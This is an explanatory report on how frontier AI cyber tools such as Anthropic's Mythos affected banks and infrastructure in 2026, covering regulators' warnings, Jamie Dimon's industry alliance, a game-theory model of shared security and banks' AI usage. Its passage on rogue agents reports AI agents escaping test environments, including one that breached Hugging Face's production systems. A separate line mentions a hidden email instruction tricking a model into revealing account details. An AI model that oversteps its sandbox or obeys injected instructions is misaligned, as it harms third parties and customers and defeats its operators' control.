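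Most accounts of the meeting rest on unnamed sources, but Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed on television that it took place. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes him as saying that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers. Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". In its launch notice, Anthropic instead made release conditional on developing its own safeguards and mentioned only "ongoing discussions" with officials.

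The Treasury was recommending a product made by Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply-chain risk. In the week of the meeting, a federal appeals court refused to suspend that label. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence signaled that the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to the administration's quarrel with the company. Regulators consider all the banks summoned important to the stability of the whole system.

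Officials in other countries had similar worries. Canada's finance ministry and central bank met bank executives that Friday. A week later Mythos dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Washington, where Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic's caution but didn't think there was a framework for governing such models.

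Bankers who had not tried the model were less sure. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* quotes an executive at a large bank in Europe who was still asking Anthropic for access. "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious," the executive said. "But it is too early to know." This was a fair response in mid-April, when most of the evidence came from the company that had built the model. The same article mentions European regulators who felt uninformed because few people in Europe had been able to test it. AISI's May results removed some of the doubt about what the model could do, but they didn't show European banks how many flaws their own systems contained.

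### How faster discovery can hurt defenders

In July 2026, two official publications explained why a tool for finding flaws might be bad for defenders, even though they can use it to find the flaws first. They were the BIS bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues and *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for dangers to the European Union's financial system as a whole.

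Both start from the old problem that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. If a new tool makes searching for weaknesses cheaper for everyone, the attacker can stop after one success, but the defender still has to deal with everything the search turns up. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack with Mythos Preview would cost about $5,000 to $10,000 in computing fees. Other leading models would cost about a fifth as much, and the cheapest models as little as $50 to $100. These are prices per attempt, and a cheap model may fail many times where a better one succeeds. Even so, criminals who could never have hired a team of specialists could afford these sums.

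#### Uneven access

Defenders benefit from a restricted model only if they are allowed to use it. The ESRB notes that access went at first mainly to American institutions and later to some European ones, though not in every EU country. It adds that a US order in June then interrupted access for everyone, and concludes that European banks can't count on early access to future models.

Small US banks have a related problem, because much of the cost of defense, such as software licenses, specialist staff and dealing with regulators, is fixed and weighs more heavily on a bank with 200 employees than on JPMorgan. Those outside Glasswing also depended on its partners to tell them about flaws in software they all used. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Anthropic changed its confidentiality agreement so that JPMorgan could, for the first time,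 formally pass such findings to community and regional banks. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, said no one "should be contractually restricted from warning others". The change did not require JPMorgan to share anything.

#### Shorter warning time

Banks have long relied on the delay between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. A researcher who finds a serious flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and allows up to 90 days for a patch before publishing. Even after publication, attackers have needed time and skill to turn a description of the flaw into an exploit that works against a particular company, and banks have used that time to test and install the patch.

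AI shortens the attackers' part of this process. A patch reveals roughly where the flaw was, and models can now use that clue quickly. The ESRB reports that the interval between the first use of an exploit and its widespread, automated use could shrink from weeks to hours. In the worst case, attackers work out how to attack unpatched systems before a bank can test and install the patch. A responsible software maker then endangers its slower customers by publishing a fix, although withholding it would leave everyone exposed.

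#### Too many flaws to fix

Security teams normally rank flaws by severity, by how likely attackers are to use them and by the harm that would follow. They fix the worst immediately and the rest later, which works as long as the worst are few. Aldasoro and colleagues count about seven newly cataloged critical flaws a day worldwide in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. They caution that the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws have also grown, so AI is only one possible cause of the increase.

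If a hypothetical bank's new AI tools found 200 flaws a week and its engineers could fix 120, the backlog would grow by 80 a week and reach 960 after 12 weeks. If the engineers fixed flaws in the order they found them, one found at the end of week 12 would wait eight weeks (960 divided by 120). Fixing 160 a week would halve the 12-week backlog to 480, but it would still be growing.

A sensible bank would fix the most serious flaws first. If only 30 of the 200 were serious, the engineers could fix those right away and the backlog would consist of minor flaws. The bank is in trouble when there are more serious flaws than its engineers can handle. With 150 serious flaws a week, 30 would go unfixed each week, adding up to 360 after 12 weeks, even if the engineers ignored everything else. Ignoring minor flaws is also unsafe, because attackers can combine several of them into a serious attack.

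The real figures for open-source software look worse than the invented ones. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and 75 had patches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most of the 90-day window still lay ahead, it had probably missed some patches, and the people doing the repairs were overloaded. It expected many more patches soon.

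By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 5,087 reported flaws of all severities and knew of patches for 629, leaving about 4,450 without a known fix. The patched share was 14% in May and 12% in November, although the May figure covers only the more serious flaws. Many of the flaws in the November count had presumably been reported recently. Still, a lack of time can no longer explain most of the shortfall, and the main cause looks like a shortage of people to make the repairs.

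#### Disruption from hurried patching

A bank can try to fix flaws faster by testing updates less. The ESRB warns that frequent, hasty changes to critical systems cause failures, and cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024 to show how large these can be. A faulty update from the security company crashed computers around the world and, by some estimates, cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. A bank's managers have to choose between leaving a known flaw open for another week and risking an outage that stops customers from paying their rent, and regulators may blame them for either.

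#### Shared software

Banks use many of the same programs, cloud services and open-source components, so a flaw in one of these exposes every bank that uses it. A financial system that can absorb disruption at one bank may not cope with disruption at many at once, particularly if it reaches a payment or clearing system that has no substitute. The ESRB doubts that banks can manage this danger individually. Even the registers of technology suppliers that EU rules require banks to keep might miss the suppliers' own suppliers.

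Aldasoro and colleagues add an economic reason for acting together, and recommend coordinated scanning and information sharing. A company that finds a flaw in widely used software bears the cost of the search, while everyone who uses the software benefits from the warning. Companies therefore search and share less than would be best for the system as a whole. Neither publication discusses the ACI, but this is a better argument for such an alliance than anything in the ACI's launch announcement, and it applies to utilities and telephone companies as much as to banks.

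The ESRB also described three hypothetical scenarios but did not estimate their probability. In the mildest, criminals use AI to attack smaller banks and cryptocurrency companies. Several crypto companies suffer catastrophic losses, while most banks lose little and only one fails. In the most severe, disruption spreads through the whole financial system. No AI-driven attack had caused damage on that scale when the ESRB published its report, so its case rests on reasoning about incentives and on laboratory tests.

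### The case that defenders gain

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually, and fuzzers offer a precedent. These tools feed a program huge amounts of random input to see what makes it crash. When programmers introduced them, people feared that attackers would benefit. Attackers did use them, but fuzzing became a standard way for developers to find flaws first. A model that can check code before release would prevent many flaws from reaching customers.

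Some benefits appeared within weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. The model also helped an unnamed bank in the program stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Companies using a separate Anthropic product, based on a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says these companies were faster than open-source maintainers because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

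Several bankers shared this optimism in April. "AI is our friend, OK?" Pick told analysts on Morgan Stanley's earnings call, as CIO Dive (2026) reported. Vince of BNY called AI a "superpower" that could serve good or evil, and he saw Mythos as entirely predictable. But shares in cybersecurity companies fell sharply after the announcement. Many observers took this as a sign that AI would make existing security products obsolete. Aldasoro and colleagues mention a more benign explanation, that fewer of these products might be needed because the models had improved companies' defenses.

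The invented bank's backlog grows only while its tools keep finding 200 flaws a week. If the old flaws start to run out and discoveries fall to 60 a week, the same engineers, fixing 120 a week, will clear the backlog of 960 in 16 weeks. Nobody yet knows whether discoveries will fall this way in practice. Monthly security fixes in Firefox rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether they will fall again, since a better model may find flaws that the last one missed.

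The disagreement is smaller than the tone of the warnings suggests. The ESRB, too, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but thinks attackers have a decisive advantage in the short to medium term. That period will last longer for some companies than for others. Mozilla writes its own browser, so it can quickly send users a repaired version. A water utility may run control software that its supplier no longer supports, in which case a better tool for finding flaws gives it a longer list of problems it can't fix.

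### Dimon's warnings, April to July

Dimon was worried about AI before the launch. In an interview at JPMorgan's new Manhattan headquarters, which Axios published in the week before his annual letter to shareholders, he said AI and AI agents make cyber risk "far worse". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he had already been briefed on Mythos. At that point AI was one of many risks on his list, which included China, the war with Iran, private credit, US government debt and "rogue AI". He also made a remark that seems relevant to what he did that summer: "We in business made a mistake in not getting more involved earlier." He was talking about the country's problems in general, which he doubted politicians alone would solve.

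Dimon's *Chairman and CEO Letter to Shareholders* (2026) is dated 6 April, the day before the launch. In it he made cybersecurity the top priority, according to Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*.

On 14 April Dimon told investors and analysts on JPMorgan's earnings call that the bank was "very well protected", with top experts and constant contact with the government, but admitted that AI had made protecting it harder. He said the bank was testing Mythos and that "it does create additional vulnerabilities". The model actually finds flaws that already exist, and Dimon described it more accurately in another comment that week, when he said Mythos "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed".

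Two weeks later, on 28 April, he was in Oslo at the investment conference of Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. An interviewer asked about his top concerns, and he answered, "Cyber." Pringle notes that Dimon's answer had been geopolitics for years. Cyber had become his most immediate worry, but he still described a breakup of the Western alliance as the gravest long-term danger to the free world.

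In early May, Dimon and Anthropic's Amodei shared a stage for the first time, and Amodei gave most of the alarming facts. He said an earlier model had found about 20 vulnerabilities in Firefox, while Mythos had found almost 300 there and probably tens of thousands elsewhere that were not yet public. Fortune observed that both men projected calm while describing a very unsettled situation. Each also had a commercial interest in the other, since Anthropic sells to banks and JPMorgan was using Anthropic's most closely guarded product.

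Dimon made his strongest remark, comparing Mythos to ballistic missiles, on 15 July at the Pennsylvania summit hosted by Senator Dave McCormick, according to Reuters. The audience may have influenced his comparison, since people at a defense summit are used to governments deciding who may own certain weapons. By then Washington had also shown that it would restrict Anthropic's models.

The missile comparison is only partly apt. Mythos had gone only to selected organizations, so Dimon's words make more sense as a warning about what would happen if such models spread. The low prices in the BIS bulletin support that warning, because an individual could afford what once took a skilled team. But JPMorgan was using Mythos to help repair weaknesses in its own systems, which a missile can't do for its target. Tight control keeps the model away from attackers, but also from small banks and utilities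 that need it for their own repairs. They can benefit only if the companies with access share what they find.

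## July and August 2026: Dimon calls other chief executives

Dimon began calling other chief executives in July 2026. Reuters reported that he also spoke that month of the "real issue" of Mythos at the summit in Pennsylvania. Reuters first reported the calls on the morning of 5 August, and Dimon confirmed much of the story on television later that day. The calls gave the ACI a job its founders had not mentioned in February, which was to work out what AI meant for the companies that keep the country's power, water, telephones and payments running.

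### The calls

Dimon personally contacted the chief executives of large banks, regional lenders and technology companies, according to Private Banker International, whose account closely follows the Reuters report. Between them, Dimon and the ACI also contacted energy, water and other utilities, telecommunications companies, airlines and railroads. It isn't clear whether Dimon called the railroads himself or the ACI's staff did.

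He and the ACI wanted the companies to reach a common view of how they were using AI, what risks it might create and what safeguards they might need. No company could do this alone, because each knew only its own arrangements. For example, if a railroad used an AI model to schedule track repairs and a bank used the same model to check its suppliers' invoices, they would have to share this information to learn that one failure at the model's developer would stop both tasks.

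The people who spoke to Reuters described the enlarged ACI as a forum where companies would share information, respond to threats, and work with officials to identify the main risks from AI and other technology. A team inside the alliance was already refocusing it and expanding its work on AI when Dimon asked companies to join.

A round of calls with possible members followed in August. FStech describes this as an initial meeting and gives the end of 2026 as the date for finalizing the group. Governance Intelligence's *The week in GRC* (2026) gives the same date for the expanded alliance to be "fully operational", which is a more demanding target because the alliance could settle its membership and rules by December without having rehearsed an emergency. No account of the plan explains what the companies would have to finish for the ACI to count as operational.

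According to FStech, the companies would also pass their conclusions about AI risks and safeguards to the Trump administration to guide policy. IBC World News' *Dimon leads industry push against AI risks* (2026) adds that they would work with government agencies to find vulnerabilities and respond to new threats. Companies will probably prefer the policy work, because it gives them influence over rules they will have to follow, while finding vulnerabilities together means telling officials about their own weak points.

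The White House did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, so the administration had not confirmed any part in the plan. However, it had just made taking part easier by replacing CIPAC with ANCHOR-CI on 1 July, the month the outreach began. None of the accounts connects the two events, but a chief executive who took Dimon's call could at least expect the ACI to have somewhere to bring its findings.

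### What Dimon confirmed

Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Dimon and the ACI each gave it a short statement supporting the effort in general terms, without confirming the number of companies or the timetable. Mastercard and Berkshire Hathaway Energy, two of the other founders, did not respond.

That afternoon, Leslie Picker of CNBC (2026) asked Dimon about the report while he was at the Los Angeles Coliseum to talk about JPMorgan's sponsorship of the 2028 Olympics. He did not dispute it, and said he was trying "to get more members". His answer lets readers separate what he stood behind from what depends on the unnamed sources.

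| Detail | Who stood behind it in August |
|---|---|
| Dimon was recruiting members for the ACI | Dimon |
| The ACI would give the government advice and take advice from it | Dimon |
| Companies would work on patching, joint exercises and sharing good practice | Dimon |
| The outreach began in July and covered more than 40 companies | Unnamed sources |
| Talks with prospective members would follow in August | Unnamed sources |
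| A team was refocusing the ACI and expanding its AI work | Unnamed sources |
| The enlarged group would be ready by the end of 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Attacks on water systems had added urgency | Unnamed sources |

People close to a recruitment drive have a reason to make it sound well advanced, since companies are more willing to join when others are joining. But the sources' account fits what Dimon said on camera, and the ACI's announcement of nearly fifty members in late September makes the scale they described believable. The year-end target is less reliable because it was a plan that the people describing it could easily change.

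When Picker asked Dimon for the best way to regulate AI, Dimon talked about what companies should do within and across their industries, and said that the government "has its own role in this". He didn't propose any regulation, though a few weeks earlier he had supported government control over access to models like Mythos. His plan for the ACI, as he described it on CNBC, was entirely voluntary.

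Dimon also played down his own part, crediting Tom Fanning, of the ACI's executive committee, with setting the group up "a long time ago" and calling himself "a support cast member". That is historically fair, since the ACI grew out of the older Tri-Sector group, but it understates what he was doing in July.

In his statement to Reuters, Dimon said the ACI's leaders had seen the need to make AI a priority "years ago". The alliance's public plans from February and May show little sign of this, although its leaders may well have discussed AI privately in the older group.

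In the CNBC interview, Dimon also explained the effort to strengthen the ACI by pointing to "Mythos and risk to physical assets", which means attackers using AI against things like pumps and substations. The work he listed fits this concern and included patching and tabletop exercises, in which managers talk through an imagined emergency so that they know whom to call in a real one.

These measures would do much less about mistakes by a company's own AI. Later in the interview, while discussing JPMorgan's use of AI, Dimon said the new models were so powerful that "they also create the risk", and gave this as the reason for the infrastructure effort. He did not name a safeguard that would apply to the bank's own systems. The unnamed sources had described an effort to understand how companies use AI, while Dimon publicly described mostly better cyber defense.

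He said companies could start some of this work without waiting for the enlarged alliance. That makes the end-of-year date less important. Two companies that already trust each other can hold an exercise next week, but comparing weaknesses across six sectors requires agreements about who sees what.

### More than 40 companies

Accounts of the Reuters report differ on whether the more than 40 companies had joined the effort or had only been contacted. InvestmentNews wrote that the outreach had "already drawn" them, which sounds as if they had joined. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East used "40-Company Effort" in its headline, but its article refers only to outreach to that many companies. IBC World News and Governance Intelligence both use "approached". Private Banker International writes that the outreach "covers" them and that the ACI had not disclosed any results.

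The companies had been approached, but there is no good evidence that they had joined by 5 August. Only InvestmentNews suggests in its text that they had, and it attributes the figure to the same Reuters sources as the other reports. Dimon and the ACI were still trying to arrange August calls to discuss possible cooperation, which companies that had already joined would not have needed.

The August accounts don't name the 40 or so companies Dimon called, so nobody can work out how many turned him down. Those companies and the nine founders add up to about the number of members that the ACI announced in September, but this doesn't show that nearly every company he called agreed to join. The alliance was already reviewing applications in May, so some of those members may have applied before he made his calls.

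### The banks' separate testing of AI models

InvestmentNews reports that banks were also working together to stress-test frontier models for security vulnerabilities, separately from the coalition's work. It doesn't name the banks or the models, or give any findings.

Its description could mean that the banks were looking for weaknesses in the models themselves, such as whether a hidden instruction in a customer's email could trick a model into revealing account details. It could also mean that they were using the models to look for weaknesses in banking software, as several had begun to do with Mythos around the time of the Treasury meeting in April. It is not clear whether that earlier testing became the joint effort.

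On either reading, the testing is for one industry, and its results would mostly help banks choose models or fix their own programs, but Dimon was recruiting across industries. A bank could test every frontier model and still not know whether its telephone company had installed last month's patches, or how long the local power company would take to restore a damaged substation.

### Rogue agents and attacks on water systems

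Two kinds of incident were in the news while Dimon was making his calls. In one, AI agents escaped the limits of a test. On 21 July OpenAI confirmed that during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, one of its agents had breached the production systems (those that serve real customers) of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers.

Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 tests in which models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, the test environment of Irregular, an outside partner. That rate, about one in 47,000, is reassuring for a single test, but less so for a large company whose agents might carry out 47,000 tasks in a day.

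The magazine presents Dimon's effort as following these events, but his outreach also began in July, possibly before OpenAI's disclosure on the 21st, so the incidents may not have prompted it. They are still relevant to the companies he was calling, because Hugging Face suffered a breach when another company's test went wrong. A power company or bank with internet-connected systems could be hit the same way, however carefully it manages its own agents.

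The other incidents were cyberattacks on water systems in Minnesota and other states, which the people who spoke to Reuters said had made the effort more urgent. InvestmentNews and IBC World News both repeat this, but neither identifies the utilities, describes any damage, says whether water service was interrupted or links the attackers to AI.

These gaps limit what we can conclude from the attacks. The term "cyberattack on a water system" covers both reading a utility's billing records and changing the amount of chlorine in the water, which could make people ill. Attackers also broke into water utilities long before models like Mythos existed, often through simple failings such as default passwords. The Minnesota attacks are therefore not evidence that AI has made such attacks more common, but they are a reason for water companies and their customers to share warnings.

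### Why a bank would need a utility's help

Dimon told CNBC that he was working across industries because "we're all reliant on each other." He said that trouble at a telecommunications company could affect the banks, and that trouble at a utility or a water company could be a huge problem for the banks and the economy. A skeptical chief executive might agree but still conclude that each company should look after its own security, because if every company did so, the whole system would be safe without calls between chief executives.

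In *Interdependent Security* (2003), the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal showed how one company's weak security can defeat another's precautions. Their main example was an airline that screens every bag its own passengers check in but still loses a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a less careful airline. Dimon did not make this argument himself, but applying their model to a bank and a utility helps show when calls like his could make a difference.

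In the model, two companies each decide whether to pay a cost *c* for protection. An unprotected company has a probability *p* of suffering a loss *L* from a direct attack and a probability *q* of passing a loss on to the other company. Protection stops all direct attacks but not losses passed on by the other company. A company can lose *L* only once, just as an airline can lose a particular plane only once.

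Suppose the loss is $100 million, the probability of a direct loss is 0.2, the probability that an unprotected partner passes one on is 0.5, and protection costs $15 million. The bank's average cost, in millions of dollars, then depends on both companies' decisions:

| | Utility protects itself | Utility does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank protects itself** | 15 | 15 + 50 = 65 |
| **Bank does not** | 20 | 20 + 40 = 60 |

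The 40 in the last cell comes from the 80% of cases in which the unprotected bank avoids a direct loss. In half of those cases, the utility passes a loss on to the bank, which adds a 40% chance of losing $100 million.

If the utility protects itself, the bank should too, because it pays 15 to avoid an average loss of 20. If the utility doesn't, the bank is better off without protection, since its average cost would be 65 with protection and 60 without it. Protection still blocks direct attacks, but half the time the loss would have come through the utility anyway, so it saves only 10 on average. The utility faces the same figures, so its best choice depends on the bank's in the same way.

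There are therefore two stable outcomes, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its decision alone. Both protect themselves at a cost of 15 each, or neither does and each loses 60 on average. This happens whenever the cost of protection lies between what it saves beside an unprotected partner and what it saves beside a protected one:

p(1 − q)L < c < pL

With these numbers, the cost of 15 falls between the limits of 10 and 20. Two companies stuck in the bad outcome pay four times as much as they need to, although neither is careless or greedy.

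Phone calls can help in this situation because each company would protect itself if it were confident that the other would. A believable promise is therefore enough, without a fine or subsidy. A chief executive can make that promise more convincingly than a security manager because the chief executive controls the budget. The promise would be even more believable in an alliance whose members later show one another what they have done.

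Outside that range, calls matter less. If protection cost only $8 million, both companies would buy it without talking to each other. If it cost $25 million, both would still be far better off protected, since each would spend $25 million instead of losing $60 million. But once the utility had paid, the bank could save money by breaking its word and accepting an average loss of $20 million. The companies would then need a binding contract, a subsidy or a government rule, and a voluntary group would probably disappoint them.

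More partners make the problem harder, and a bank depends on power, telephone and water companies. If each unprotected partner independently has a 50% chance of passing on a loss, the bank's own protection saves an average of 10 with one unprotected partner, 5 with two and 2.5 with three. Protection costs 15, so even one unprotected partner makes it save less than it costs, even if all the others have protected themselves.

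This argument favors recruiting widely, which fits poorly with the selective membership that the ACI's leaders had described to Cybersecurity Dive. Dimon told CNBC that the effort was "not just big companies", that it should help all banks, and that people in the utility business should want every utility to have protection. A small water company outside the alliance could be the holdout that matters to a nearby bank.

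Better attack tools could push companies toward either outcome. If AI doubles the probability of a direct loss to 0.4, protection saves the bank 20 even if its partner is unprotected, so the bank will buy it without waiting for others. If AI instead makes trouble spread more easily, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.8, the saving falls to 4 and the bank has less reason to act alone. If both happen, the saving is 8, which is still below the cost of protection. Even justified warnings about AI may therefore not persuade companies to protect themselves individually.

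#### Where the model fits badly

The assumption that a company can lose only once fits a plane better than a bank. A bank can have a break-in in March and a blackout in June, and lose money both times. If losses simply add up, an unprotected bank beside an unprotected utility loses 70 on average (20 + 50), compared with 65 if it protects itself. The bank should then protect itself whatever the utility does, so the bad outcome is no longer stable. Real losses fall somewhere in between, because a blackout adds little to a bank's losses on a day when hackers have already shut it down.

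The chosen numbers also make the partner unusually dangerous. If a utility can pass on a loss only after suffering one itself, and is no more exposed than the bank, then *q* can't be higher than 0.2. Protection would then save at least 16 for a company whose partner is unprotected, so both companies would pay the 15 without any coordination. A value of 0.5 makes more sense for a poorly defended water plant beside a well-defended bank, but the model assumes the two companies are alike.

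Banks can also protect themselves against their partners' failures. A backup generator or a second telephone line makes an outage elsewhere less likely to cause a loss at the bank. The model omits these defenses, which weaken the case for depending on a utility's promises, at least for outages short enough that the generator's fuel lasts. It also omits mistakes by a company's own AI agents, which were among the topics Dimon's recruits were supposed to discuss.

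The most important difference is probably that banks depend on power companies much more than power companies depend on banks. A bank can't open its branches without electricity, while a power company can keep generating for some time if one of its banks is down. Suppose a small utility would lose only $10 million on average from direct attacks, and protection would cost $15 million. The utility won't pay for it, even if every bank in the state has perfect security, and a reassuring call from Dimon gives it no reason to.

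If the bank is already protected, the utility's protection would save it another $50 million on average, so it could cover the utility's $5 million shortfall and still come out well ahead. Lending the utility engineers or giving it patches that a larger company had already tested would also work, if that lowered the utility's cost from $15 million to below $10 million. Other local companies would benefit from the same help, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to provide it. An alliance could divide the cost among them. In August Dimon was offering shared practices and joint exercises, which might lower a small utility's costs somewhat, but neither he nor the people who spoke to Reuters mentioned paying for its defenses.

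## Mid-2026: how banks use AI in daily work

Dimon wanted companies to compare how they were using AI, and he began calling them in July 2026. On 14 July, three of the largest US banks told investors how widely they used it. AI tools had reached nearly everyone at the two banks that gave staff figures, but it is much harder to tell how much of the work was done with them.

### Users, prompts and approved uses

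Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, gave the most detail. He said on the bank's call that over 200,000 employees were "actively using" AI tools and were sending more than 400,000 prompts, or typed requests, a day (Bank of America, 2026). On the other two calls, Jane Fraser said nearly nine in ten people at Citigroup used its AI tools, and Dimon said JPMorgan had nearly 1,000 live uses of AI (CIO Dive, 2026).

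| Bank | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Over 200,000 | Employees using AI tools |
| Bank of America | Over 400,000 a day | Prompts |
| Bank of America | Over 300 | Approved uses of AI |
| Bank of America | 114 | Live uses of generative AI |
| Bank of America | 34 | Fully implemented uses |
| Citigroup | Nearly 9 in 10 | Employees using AI tools |
| JPMorgan | Nearly 1,000 | Uses of AI |

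Bank of America had 211,304 employees, according to Morningstar's *Bank of America's stock reverses premarket decline* (2026), so about 95% of them counted as users. But those 200,000 users sent 400,000 prompts a day, an average of only two each.

Use probably varies widely around the average. If 20,000 programmers and analysts each sent 18 prompts a day, they would account for 360,000 of the total, and everyone else would each send about one a week on average. The count also gives a request for a synonym the same weight as a prompt that sets an agent to work for an hour. It excludes AI that nobody prompts, such as the models that check card payments.

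The word "using" is also vague. Constellation Research's *Bank of America's AI usage* describes the 200,000 as employees whom the bank has "enabled" to use AI, which could include people who have the tools but rarely open them. Investors also can't tell from Fraser's figure whether the typical Citigroup employee uses AI hourly or once a month.

Moynihan did not define his three categories. In ordinary usage, an approved use is one the bank has allowed, a live use is one that some employees rely on for real work, and a fully implemented use has reached everyone it was meant for. For example, a tool that summarizes customer calls might be approved in March, go live with 50 people in June and reach all 5,000 call-center staff the following year.

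Moynihan also didn't make clear whether the 34 fully implemented uses were among the 300 approved or the 114 live. CIO Dive counted them among the 300, which would mean about 11% of approved uses were complete. If he meant the 114 live generative uses, the share is 30%. Either way, most of the uses the bank had approved were not yet fully part of daily work.

JPMorgan's count is less certain. CIO Dive called the nearly 1,000 uses "live", but PYMNTS's *Dimon Says AI Will Make Banking Better and Tougher* described them as "under development" and said roughly 50 were the bank's largest efforts. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan's record Q2 profit rides trading and dealmaking surge* (2026) said the bank had "built" them. The count doesn't mean that JPMorgan uses three times as much AI as Bank of America, because one bank can count document review as a single use while another counts contracts, tax forms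 and loan files separately. JPMorgan's total also includes older machine learning for fraud and marketing.

Headcount is a better sign of change at JPMorgan. Some functions had cut theirs by 30% to 40% because of automation, InvestmentNews reported from Dimon's remarks, and the bank moved many of those people to other jobs. Lori Beer, its chief information officer, had said in May that the technology could already do more than the organization could absorb, a gap she called a "capability overhang". That would explain why approvals run so far ahead of full implementation.

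### From usage counts to dollars

Fortune (2026) reported that Bank of America's finance chief, Alastair Borthwick, gave AI part of the credit for the bank's 59% efficiency ratio, which was down from 62% a year earlier. The ratio is operating expenses divided by revenue, so lower is better.

The ratio of expenses to revenue did improve, but that is weak evidence of AI's effect. Morningstar reported that revenue rose 14.6% while expenses rose 8.4%, and much of the extra revenue came from busy markets. Investment banking fees rose 50% and trading revenue 33%. AI may have held expenses down or helped bankers win business, but the ratio would have improved in a quarter like that even without it.

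By autumn some banks were giving dollar figures. On 14 September Moynihan told a Barclays conference that Bank of America was getting $800 million in benefits from 130 to 140 AI projects, at a cost of $400 million. The bank planned to double its AI budget the next year, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (2026). The number of projects doesn't match any of the July counts. The closest is the 114 live generative uses, which may have grown since then.

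It is unclear from Moynihan's sentence whether the $800 million is an annual saving. If it is, it is a good return on $400 million but only about 1% of the bank's yearly expenses of roughly $74 billion, before subtracting what the projects cost.

Maricic (2026), in *listen for the AI number on next week's bank calls*, examined 919 earnings calls by 60 large financial firms since January 2023. Only S&P Global gave a specific dollar figure for what AI had saved or earned it, about $9 million a year from a transcription tool. Analysts asked for such a figure 29 times and never got one. Maricic sells financial firms advice on controlling AI costs, so he gains if they worry about returns, but anyone with the transcripts can check his count.

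Banks disclose more outside earnings calls. Mousavizadeh and Ayles found in *Sticker shock* that more than a quarter of the 50 banks Evident tracks had published an actual or projected benefit from AI. Many of these figures are targets several years off. Canada's BMO expects $720 million by 2030, and Santander expects $1.2 billion by 2028.

Dimon said in June 2025 that JPMorgan got about $2 billion in benefits from $2 billion of AI spending. Four months later Barnum, his finance chief, told analysts that savings from AI were "hard to prove". A lawyer who reviews a contract in one hour instead of three saves two hours, but the bank saves money only if it employs fewer lawyers, sends less work to outside firms, or gets something valuable from the time.

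### Who keeps the gains

The investment firm D.A. Davidson asked banks in mid-2026 what they expected from AI over the next two to three years. On average, the 73 respondents predicted that expenses would fall by 4.5% to 5% and revenue would rise by 2.5% to 3%, S&P Global reported. Banks with more than $50 billion in assets expected expenses to fall by 5.6% and revenue to rise by 3.1%. Only 11% of all respondents, or about eight, thought the cost savings were measurable.

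S&P Global describes the expected cost benefit as about twice the revenue benefit. In dollars, though, the two may be nearly equal, because a bank's expenses are smaller than its revenue. A bank with $100 million in revenue and $60 million in expenses would save $3 million from a 5% cut in expenses and gain $3 million from a 3% rise in revenue. Together, these changes would raise its profit before loan losses and tax from $40 million to $46 million, or 15%.

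Dimon doubts that banks will keep such a gain. "You don't uniquely benefit from AI," he said on the July call, and he called customers the "ultimate beneficiary". He reasoned that competition would turn higher productivity into better products, lower costs and fewer errors. If one bank in the example saves $3 million, it can keep the money. Once its rivals buy the same tools, one of them will use the savings to offer cheaper loans or higher deposit rates, and the others will have to follow or lose business.

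The survey and Dimon's view are compatible, since early savings can reach shareholders before competition forces banks to pass them on to customers. How long that takes depends on customers, many of whom stay with the same bank for years even when another pays more interest. AI suppliers will also take a share of the savings. Maricic found that AI costs came up on 53% of financial firms' calls in the latest season, up from 3% in late 2022.

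Based on conversations with bank managers, D.A. Davidson's analysts expect many banks to spend what they save in back offices on more staff who bring in revenue. Total expenses might then hardly fall.

The respondents were predicting their own success, and nearly nine in ten doubted they could measure the savings. Their averages are better evidence of what banks are planning for than of what AI will deliver. The averages still help explain why banks adopt AI despite the risks Dimon describes. If he is right about competition, a bank that held back would still see its profits fall, because its rivals would offer customers better prices.

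### Fraud detection, step by step

Fraud detection is among the oldest uses of AI in banking, and usually involves a prediction model rather than one that generates text. When a customer taps a card, the bank's system collects the amount, the shop, the place and time, and the card's recent history. For an online payment, it may also check the device. The model, trained on past payments that include some customers reported as fraudulent, uses this information to score how suspicious the payment looks.

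The bank then applies a rule that lets low-scoring payments through, asks the customer to confirm doubtful ones, and blocks those with the highest scores. This has to happen while the customer waits at the till, so no employee can look at the payment first. The first person to check a flagged payment is often the customer, who gets a "Was this you?" text message. Investigators review some of the flagged payments afterwards.

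Choosing where to set the threshold is harder than it sounds, because fraud is rare. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day and 1,000 of them are fraudulent:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments caught, out of 1,000 | 900 | 700 |
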